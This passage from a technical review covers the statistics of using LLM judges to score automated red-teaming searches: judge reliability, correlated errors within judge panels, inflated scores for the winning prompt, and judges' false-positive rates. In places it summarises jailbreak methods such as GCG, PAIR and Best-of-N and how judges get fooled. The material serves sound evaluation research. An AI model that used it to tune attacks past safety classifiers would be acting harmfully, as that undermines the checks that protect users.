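Newer judges do better on some tasks, but not clearly on safety. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. The three models averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general test of judges, and 71% on 300 pairs from a safety dataset, compared with 65% on the safety pairs for five much smaller open-weight models. Some of the remaining errors may be in the dataset's labels.

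### How generalizability theory separates the sources of error

Generalizability theory comes from educational testing, where several examiners may mark the same work. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* explains its two stages. A G-study estimates how much variance comes from each source, and a D-study uses those estimates to predict how precise other designs would be.

A small made-up example shows the arithmetic. Two judges each score three responses twice.

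| Response | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 and 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.9 and 1.0 |

The G-study estimates four variances:

1. **Repetition.** Each pair of repeated scores differs by 0.1, which gives a variance of 0.1²/2 = 0.005.
2. **Disagreement about particular responses.** On average, Judge 2 scores A higher by 0.2, B by 0 and C by 0.4. These gaps have a variance of 0.04. Subtracting the 0.005 due to repetition and dividing by two judges leaves 0.0175.
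3. **Strictness.** The average gap is 0.2, and its square is 0.04. Chance disagreement over three responses accounts for 0.04/3 of that. Half of the remainder is 0.013.
4. **Real differences between responses.** The averages for A, B and C are 0.15, 0.45 and 0.75, with a variance of 0.09. Disagreement and repetition account for 0.01, which leaves 0.08.

The D-study can then compare ways of adding calls. If the same judges score every response, strictness doesn't affect the ranking, so only the first two variances count as error. One call to one judge has an error variance of 0.005 + 0.0175 = 0.0225. Averaging a hundred calls to that judge lowers it to 0.0176, while averaging one call to each of two judges lowers it to 0.0113. The errors of repeated calls to one judge have a correlation of 0.0175/0.0225 = 0.78, so averaging any number of them reduces the error variance no more than 1.3 independent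 calls would.

The same analysis can include wording as another source of error if each judge scores the responses under several versions of its instructions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) does this with simulated scores for 120 responses, using three judge models, four wordings and five repeats. It calculates a generalizability coefficient, which is the variance from real differences divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance in the ranking. With one model and one wording, the coefficient is 0.74 for a single call and 0.78 for five. Four calls split across two models and two wordings raise it to 0.88.

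Repeated calls alone would have made the judges look much more reliable, since the agreement between repeats was 0.91 to 0.94 for every combination of model and wording. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes an extreme case, a pilot in which a judge's scores for 20 responses did not change between two runs. The reliability coefficient was 1.000, but a bad judge with equally consistent scores would have had the same coefficient. In a simulation of a judge whose scores never vary under a given wording, comparing three wordings lowered the coefficient to 0.865.

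A pilot with few judges gives only a rough idea of how much judges differ. In Kishore's example, the estimated variance in strictness among three models was 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Wordings are easier to add than models, and Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings.

Anand applied the theory to 350,000 real judgments, using nine judges to score 42 systems (language models under different prompts) on several benchmarks. More test questions can't remove a judge's tendency to favour particular systems. With one judge, the coefficient therefore has a ceiling,

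(variance between systems)/(variance between systems + variance from judges favouring particular systems).

On MT-Bench, the set of general conversation questions, the ceiling was 0.60 with all nine judges and 0.80 with only the six current ones. The formula also applies to red-teaming if prompts replace systems and new responses replace test questions. A judge's tendency to favour particular prompts then remains, however many new responses it scores.

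The ceiling was much higher, at 0.986, when judges compared two systems' answers directly instead of grading each on a scale, so one judge was enough. A search could use direct comparison, since each step compares a candidate with the current prompt. But judges chose a system 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so the search would have to present each pair in both orders. Direct comparisons also don't measure how harmful the winner is, and Anand's systems were answering ordinary questions.

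High reliability doesn't mean high accuracy. As Stanford AIMS Lab puts it, a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but inaccurate. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) notes that variance estimates describe how much verdicts vary, while the accuracy of a vote also depends on whether the verdicts lean towards the right answer. Kishore built a preference for longer responses into the simulated models, and none of the reliability or agreement measures revealed it. It appeared only after Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with response length.

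### Whether a panel of judges helps

Averaging different judges may partly cancel their biases, whereas averaging repeated calls to one judge keeps its bias. Kohli reports that Verga and colleagues (2024) found panels of smaller, varied models better than single large judges on six datasets. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* averaged over three judges and five wordings on 4,676 pairs of answers that people had voted on. Agreement with the human votes rose from 67.0% to 72.5% when judges graded each answer from 1 to 5, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared the answers directly.

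A panel also doesn't have to need more responses or calls than a single judge. If the trials on a prompt rotate evenly among three judges, each trial still needs one response and one call, and the bias of the average score is the mean of the three judges' biases. Every prompt should get the same mix of judges, so that a strict judge doesn't put some prompts at a disadvantage.

The main objection is that judges tend to make the same errors. Kohli asked nine judges from seven model families to classify the logical relationship between two sentences, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding any number of similar judges would raise that to at most about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their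 errors had been independent. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%, and on two further datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Verga and colleagues' result can still be right, because a panel may beat a typical judge but lose to the best one, and finding the best one requires trusted labels.

Stronger judges shared even more of their errors in Hossain and colleagues' tests. On RewardBench, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Averaging their scores would reduce the standard deviation of the error by only 16% compared with using one judge. On the safety pairs, the correlation was 0.60, and the majority vote was right 68% of the time, while the judges averaged 71% individually.

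Choosing judges from different companies does not reliably reduce the correlation between them. Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between frontier judges from different providers (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, found a lower correlation across model families (0.34) than within them (0.53). Even so, the 21 configurations were equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges.

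In Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five weaker, open-weight judges to six frontier ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9 on RewardBench, and to 3.1 instead of 2.0 on the safety pairs. The mixed panel had the highest accuracy on the safety pairs, 71.3%, but on RewardBench it scored 91.5%, below the 93.3% of the three judges from different companies. Adding less correlated judges doesn't always make a panel more accurate, since weaker judges also make more errors.

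These correlations come from errors on single items. None of these studies measured how far judges share prompt-level biases, which is what a search by scored trials depends on. A tester could estimate this by having people label several responses to each of a few dozen prompts, then comparing the judges' average errors on each prompt. For single items, Kohli's estimate of the panel's worth stabilized after about 200 labelled examples.

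## How picking the highest score overstates it, and what confirmation costs

Most searches end by returning the prompt with the highest average score. That score is too high on average, even if the judge has no bias, because a prompt is more likely to come first when its errors happen to raise its score. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased.

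### How large the overstatement is

Suppose that N prompts have the same true score, and that the error in each prompt's average follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. The winner is then the prompt with the largest error, and the expected size of that error is at most

σ√(2 ln N).

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) proves this as follows. For any positive number s, exp(s × largest error) is at most the sum of exp(s × error) over all N prompts. Each term in the sum has an expected value of exp(s²σ²/2), so the sum has an expected value of N exp(s²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by s shows that the expected largest error is at most ln(N)/s + sσ²/2. This bound is smallest at s = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N). The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent.

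In the running example, 25 trials per prompt give σ = 0.25/√25 = 0.05. For 3,000 equally harmless prompts, √(2 ln N) is 4.0, so the highest score overstates harm by at most about 0.20 on average. If the errors are independent, the average overstatement is about 0.18. Searching ten times as many prompts raises the bound only to 0.23, while running four times as many trials per prompt halves it to 0.10.

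The overstatement is smaller when the prompts really differ. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives it as

√(V(1 − λ)) × m_N,

where V is the variance of the errors, λ is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences, and m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve, about 3.5 for 3,000 draws. If true scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 across prompts, λ is 0.9 and the winner looks only about 0.06 too harmful. The effect is therefore largest when the search has found nothing and all its prompts are about equally harmless.

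A local search makes this kind of selection at every step, because it keeps the candidates that scored well. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes a candidate that is worse than the current version by exactly one standard deviation of the noise. Its error averages zero over all comparisons, but 1.53 standard deviations over the comparisons it wins. When the prompt with a harm of 0.52 beats the one with 0.60 after one trial each, it looks more harmful by about 0.25 on average.

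### Fresh scores remove the noise but not the bias

Scores collected after the selection contain new noise that did not influence the choice, so their average is correct apart from the judge's bias. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, apply this principle to prompt tuning for ordinary tasks. They freeze the shortlist when the search ends and evaluate it on separate test items, using some to choose a candidate and others to measure its performance.

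Prompt-level bias also helps a prompt to win, and it remains in fresh scores from the same judge. If this bias has a standard deviation of 0.05 across the 3,000 equally harmless prompts, the same as the noise in the averages, the winner looks about 0.25 too harmful, half because of noise and half because of bias. Fresh scores from the same judge lower the winner's score by about 0.125, but the 0.125 due to bias remains.

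Running 100 search trials per prompt instead of 25 reduces the total overstatement only from 0.25 to 0.20. The part that comes from bias rises from 0.125 to about 0.16, because with less noise the search is better at finding prompts that the judge overrates.

*SARSteer* (2025), a study of defences for audio models, gives an example of such a bias. People checked 500 judged responses and found 43 false alarms and 3 misses. In every false alarm, the model had refused and then added harmless remarks on the same topic, such as why the request was dangerous. A prompt that reliably draws such responses would keep its high score however many fresh trials were run.

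When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, target and judge. Not all of that drop is overstatement, because the rule is stricter than an average. A prompt that succeeds 90% of the time passes ten trials in a row only 35% of the time. With the judge's sampling temperature at 0, the rates didn't fall, because the judge repeated its verdicts, including any wrong ones.

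### When harm is rare, most positives are false

Many judges give a yes-or-no verdict, and a searcher wants to know how many of the positives are real. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that reported many successes, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper explains this with Bayes' rule:

precision = πs/(πs + (1 − π)a).

Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful. The harm rate π is the share of all responses that are harmful. The judge's sensitivity s is the share of harmful responses it flags, and its false-positive rate a is the share of harmless responses it flags.

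Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is harmful, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. Of 100,000 responses, 100 are harmful, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the 1,089 flagged responses are harmful. Perfect sensitivity would raise this to 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%.

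Real judges often have false-positive rates above 1%. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 responses, 48 of which a human annotator had labelled harmful. They give the errors of four evaluators. The false-positive rates of these four work out at 0.6% to 4.5%, and their precision ranges from 22% to 82%. The most precise, the HarmBench classifier, caught only 27 of the 48 harmful responses. If 1 in 1,000 responses were harmful and its error rates stayed the same, its precision would drop from 82% to about 9%.

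*AICompanionBench* (2026) tested judges on conversations with AI companions and found false-positive rates of 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 23% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% for GPT-5.4. If 1 response in 1,000 were harmful and a judge had a 9% false-positive rate and 90% sensitivity, only about 1% of the responses it flagged would be harmful.

Precision recovers once the search finds a prompt that works. If a prompt draws harmful responses 30% of the time, about 97% of the positives on that prompt from the judge with the 1% false-positive rate are correct. So several positives on one prompt are much better evidence than the same number spread over many prompts, unless the judge is biased towards that prompt.

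### What people found when they checked the positives

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports 6,642 human labels on responses that automated attacks had drawn from four open-weight models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen-3-32B. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and compared five methods:

- direct prompting, which sends the request unchanged and samples several responses
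- GCG, which optimises text added to the request without consulting a judge
- GCG-REINFORCE, which uses a judge's scores in that optimisation
- PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt
- Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts with random variations and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful

StrongREJECT, an automated judge, scored every response, and people labelled only those it scored above 0.5. They used a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. They rated whether the target model tried to comply, so a response could count as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice.

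People found 1,437 of the responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's positives in this sample were false alarms. The paper's text gives the harmful share as 78%, but these counts make it 22%, which also fits the paper's statement that the number of responses falls as the harm rating rises.

The researchers then tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on 2,746 of these responses. Half were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives two figures for the judges' average accuracy, 53% and 57%. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma. A different threshold would not have helped much. Across the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one between 48% and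 64% of the time.

Among the responses that people labelled, ratings of harm stayed roughly level as the attacks continued to optimise. The judges' accuracy also stayed roughly level.

In the paper's main example, correcting the reported success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision moved Best-of-N from the highest rate to the lowest. The selection effect explains why the correction lowers Best-of-N's rate most: it makes many attempts, and each harmless response is another chance for a false positive. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, 10,000 of them will almost certainly include at least one false positive.

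This correction can be too severe for a request with several positives. If each positive had an independent 22% chance of being real, ten positives would include at least one real one 92% of the time, though false alarms on one request are probably not independent. The researchers recommend collecting several positives per request instead of stopping at the first.

The researchers labeled only StrongREJECT's positives, which limits what the accuracy figures show. This filter removed easy cases such as plain refusals, and a judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would score 50% on the balanced set. Near-chance accuracy therefore doesn't describe how these judges perform on an ordinary mix of responses, and the labels can't show how much harm StrongREJECT missed. The researchers say the filter also helps explain why the harm ratings stayed flat, because it left out most refusals from the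 early stages. But the filter doesn't weaken the 22% figure, since a searcher who relies on StrongREJECT would see these same positives.

The judges were also specialised safety models, and frontier models may do better. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed closely with a human annotator on 185 responses, with a kappa of 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But a newer model is not always a better judge. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 matched human labels on 82% of 200 responses, while the much older GPT-4o-mini matched them on 93%. The 22% figure may be too pessimistic for a frontier judge, but neither study tested responses that a search had selected for their high scores, so nobody can say by how much without labelling such responses.

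*A Coin Flip for Safety* also offers a benchmark of 41 requests on which the judges averaged 70% accuracy. The researchers chose the requests with the highest judge accuracy and measured that accuracy on the same labels, so the selection has probably inflated the 70% too.

### Good scores overall, poor choices among finalists

A judge that can tell refusals from blatant harm may still rank the leading prompts poorly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a similar problem with judging the quality of ordinary answers. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 questions, and the program picked the highest-scoring one for each question. Across all answers, the scores correlated at 0.47 with reference ratings, but the picks achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved. GPT-5 picked the best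 answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

Most of the overall correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference ratings came from some questions having better answers than others. That doesn't help to choose among answers to the same question, where the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs were tied.

Adding deliberately bad answers to the test raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 without making the judge better at separating similar answers. A test set full of plain refusals inflates a safety judge's correlation in the same way. A tester should instead check the judge on responses to the finalists.

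The gap was smaller for better judges. On 500 of the questions, GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.70 within questions and achieved 69% of the possible improvement, while Llama-3.3-70B achieved 19%. Comparing answers directly also helped when there were only two, raising GPT-5's share from 21% to 61%. But in a stricter test with four answers, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

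### The price of a confirmation stage

A tester who wants to claim that a prompt is at least as harmful as stated needs only a lower limit. Hoeffding's inequality for one direction lacks the factor of 2 inside the logarithm, so the number of fresh trials is

n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 149.8, which rounds up to 150 trials. If their average score is 0.85, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the prompt's expected score from this judge is at least 0.75. The search over 3,000 prompts with 25 trials each took 75,000 trials, so confirming its winner adds only 150 trials, or 0.2%.

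Confirming ten finalists takes more trials, because all ten limits should hold at once. Each limit can therefore have a failure probability of only 0.005, which requires ln(200)/0.02 ≈ 265 trials per finalist, or 2,650 in total. The tester may then report whichever finalist has the highest limit, because the smaller failure probability already accounts for choosing among the ten.

Choosing a leader first and confirming it afterwards takes fewer trials. The total is 400, with 25 fresh trials for each of the ten finalists and 150 more for the leader. The leader's true score may be lower than the best finalist's, but by no more than about 0.08 on average if the judge has no bias. Only the last 150 trials can count towards the lower limit, because the leader's first 25 influenced the choice.

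If the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, an exact calculation can save trials on prompts that almost always succeed. A prompt with a 90% success rate has less than a 5% chance of succeeding 29 times in a row. If 29 fresh trials all succeed, the tester can therefore claim a rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Making the same claim with Hoeffding's inequality would take 150 trials, all successful.

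### Stopping early

These calculations assume that the tester fixed the number of trials in advance. Many red-teaming tools instead stop at the first harmful verdict. The last trial is then always a success, so the trials are no longer a fair sample. If a prompt's true success rate is 5% and the tester divides successes by trials after stopping, the reported rate averages about 16%. One time in 20, the first trial succeeds and the tester reports a rate of 100%. The usual bell-curve interval then has zero width, because a single score shows no variation.

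Checking a running average after each trial and stopping when it looks good enough causes a similar error. If the scores follow a bell curve, a test with a 5% false-positive rate at a single look has a rate of about 14% with five equally spaced looks, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. The rate approaches 100% as the number of looks grows.

Confidence sequences solve this problem. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every trial, and with probability 1 − δ all of these intervals contain the true value at once. The tester can therefore look at any time and stop for any reason. One construction tests each possible value m of the prompt's average score with an imaginary bet:

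1. Start with a capital of 1.
2. Before each trial, choose a stake b between 0 and 1/m.
3. After the trial, multiply the capital by 1 + b(S − m), where S is the score.
4. Rule out m if the capital ever reaches 1/δ.

If the average score is m, the expected capital stays at 1, and by a theorem of Jean Ville, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The bets therefore rule out m when the capital reaches 1/δ, which is 20 at 95% confidence. The lower limit is the lowest value they have not ruled out. For m = 0.5 and b = 1, a score of 0.9 multiplies the capital by 1.4, so a prompt that scores 0.9 every time rules out 0.5 after nine trials.

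The freedom to stop early costs relatively little. A related construction for scores between 0 and 1 has a margin after n trials of

√((n/4 + 7) × ln((n/4 + 7)/(7δ²)))/n

in either direction. At 95% confidence the margin reaches 0.1 after 231 trials, compared with 185 for a number fixed in advance. The constant 7 suits samples of about this size.

A confidence sequence for one prompt accounts for repeated looks at its scores, but not for choosing that prompt from among 3,000. A tester who reuses the search's scores has to divide δ by 3,000, so the capital must reach 60,000 instead of 20. At the same rate of growth, that takes about 3.7 times as many trials. A confidence sequence also doesn't correct the judge's bias.

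### Fresh calls, a second judge or people

The ways of confirming a prompt differ in the errors they can remove.

| Check | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Same judge, same response | Judge noise | Luck in the response, all judge bias |
| Same judge, fresh responses | Judge noise and luck in the response | Prompt-level bias |
| Second judge, fresh responses | Also bias that only the first judge has | Bias that both judges share |
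| Human labels, fresh responses | Also bias that the judges share | Human error and disagreement about what counts as harm |

In the rare-harm example, 90 of the first judge's 1,089 positives were real and the rest were false alarms. A second judge with the same error rates and independent errors would confirm 81 of the real positives and about 10 of the false alarms, raising precision from 8% to 89%. But if the second judge repeated half of the false alarms, about 500 would remain and precision would be 14%.

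Judges share errors, so the real gain is usually somewhere in between. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that when three judges were all wrong about a response, the fourth judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%.

Judges also miss the same harmful responses, which matters when a search finds nothing. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), a commercial judge confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30, when about 3 would be expected if the two judges' errors were independent. In a separate audit, people found ten harmful responses that the commercial judge had confidently passed. No other language-model judge, including frontier models, caught more than one of the ten.

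Disagreement between judges can show where human labels are most useful. Of the 1,040 responses in Wan and colleagues' study, all eight evaluators flagged 10 and none flagged 918. They disagreed on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 responses that the annotator had labelled harmful. Labelling only the 122 responses that at least one evaluator flagged, instead of all 1,040, would have found at least 39 of the 48.

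People make errors too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reviewed 90 labelling assignments and found 95% agreement on whether responses were harmful. Wan and colleagues relied on one annotator, who could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. They also note that labels depend on whether harm means following the instruction or producing something that could hurt someone, so the tester should write down the criterion before labelling starts.

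Human labels are affordable for a single finalist. In the running example, responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.20, so 16 accurate labels measure the prompt's true score to within about 0.1, by the bell-curve formula. The tester could run 150 fresh trials with the judge and have people label 16 of those responses. The 16 must be chosen at random, because labelling the highest-scoring ones would bring back the selection effect.
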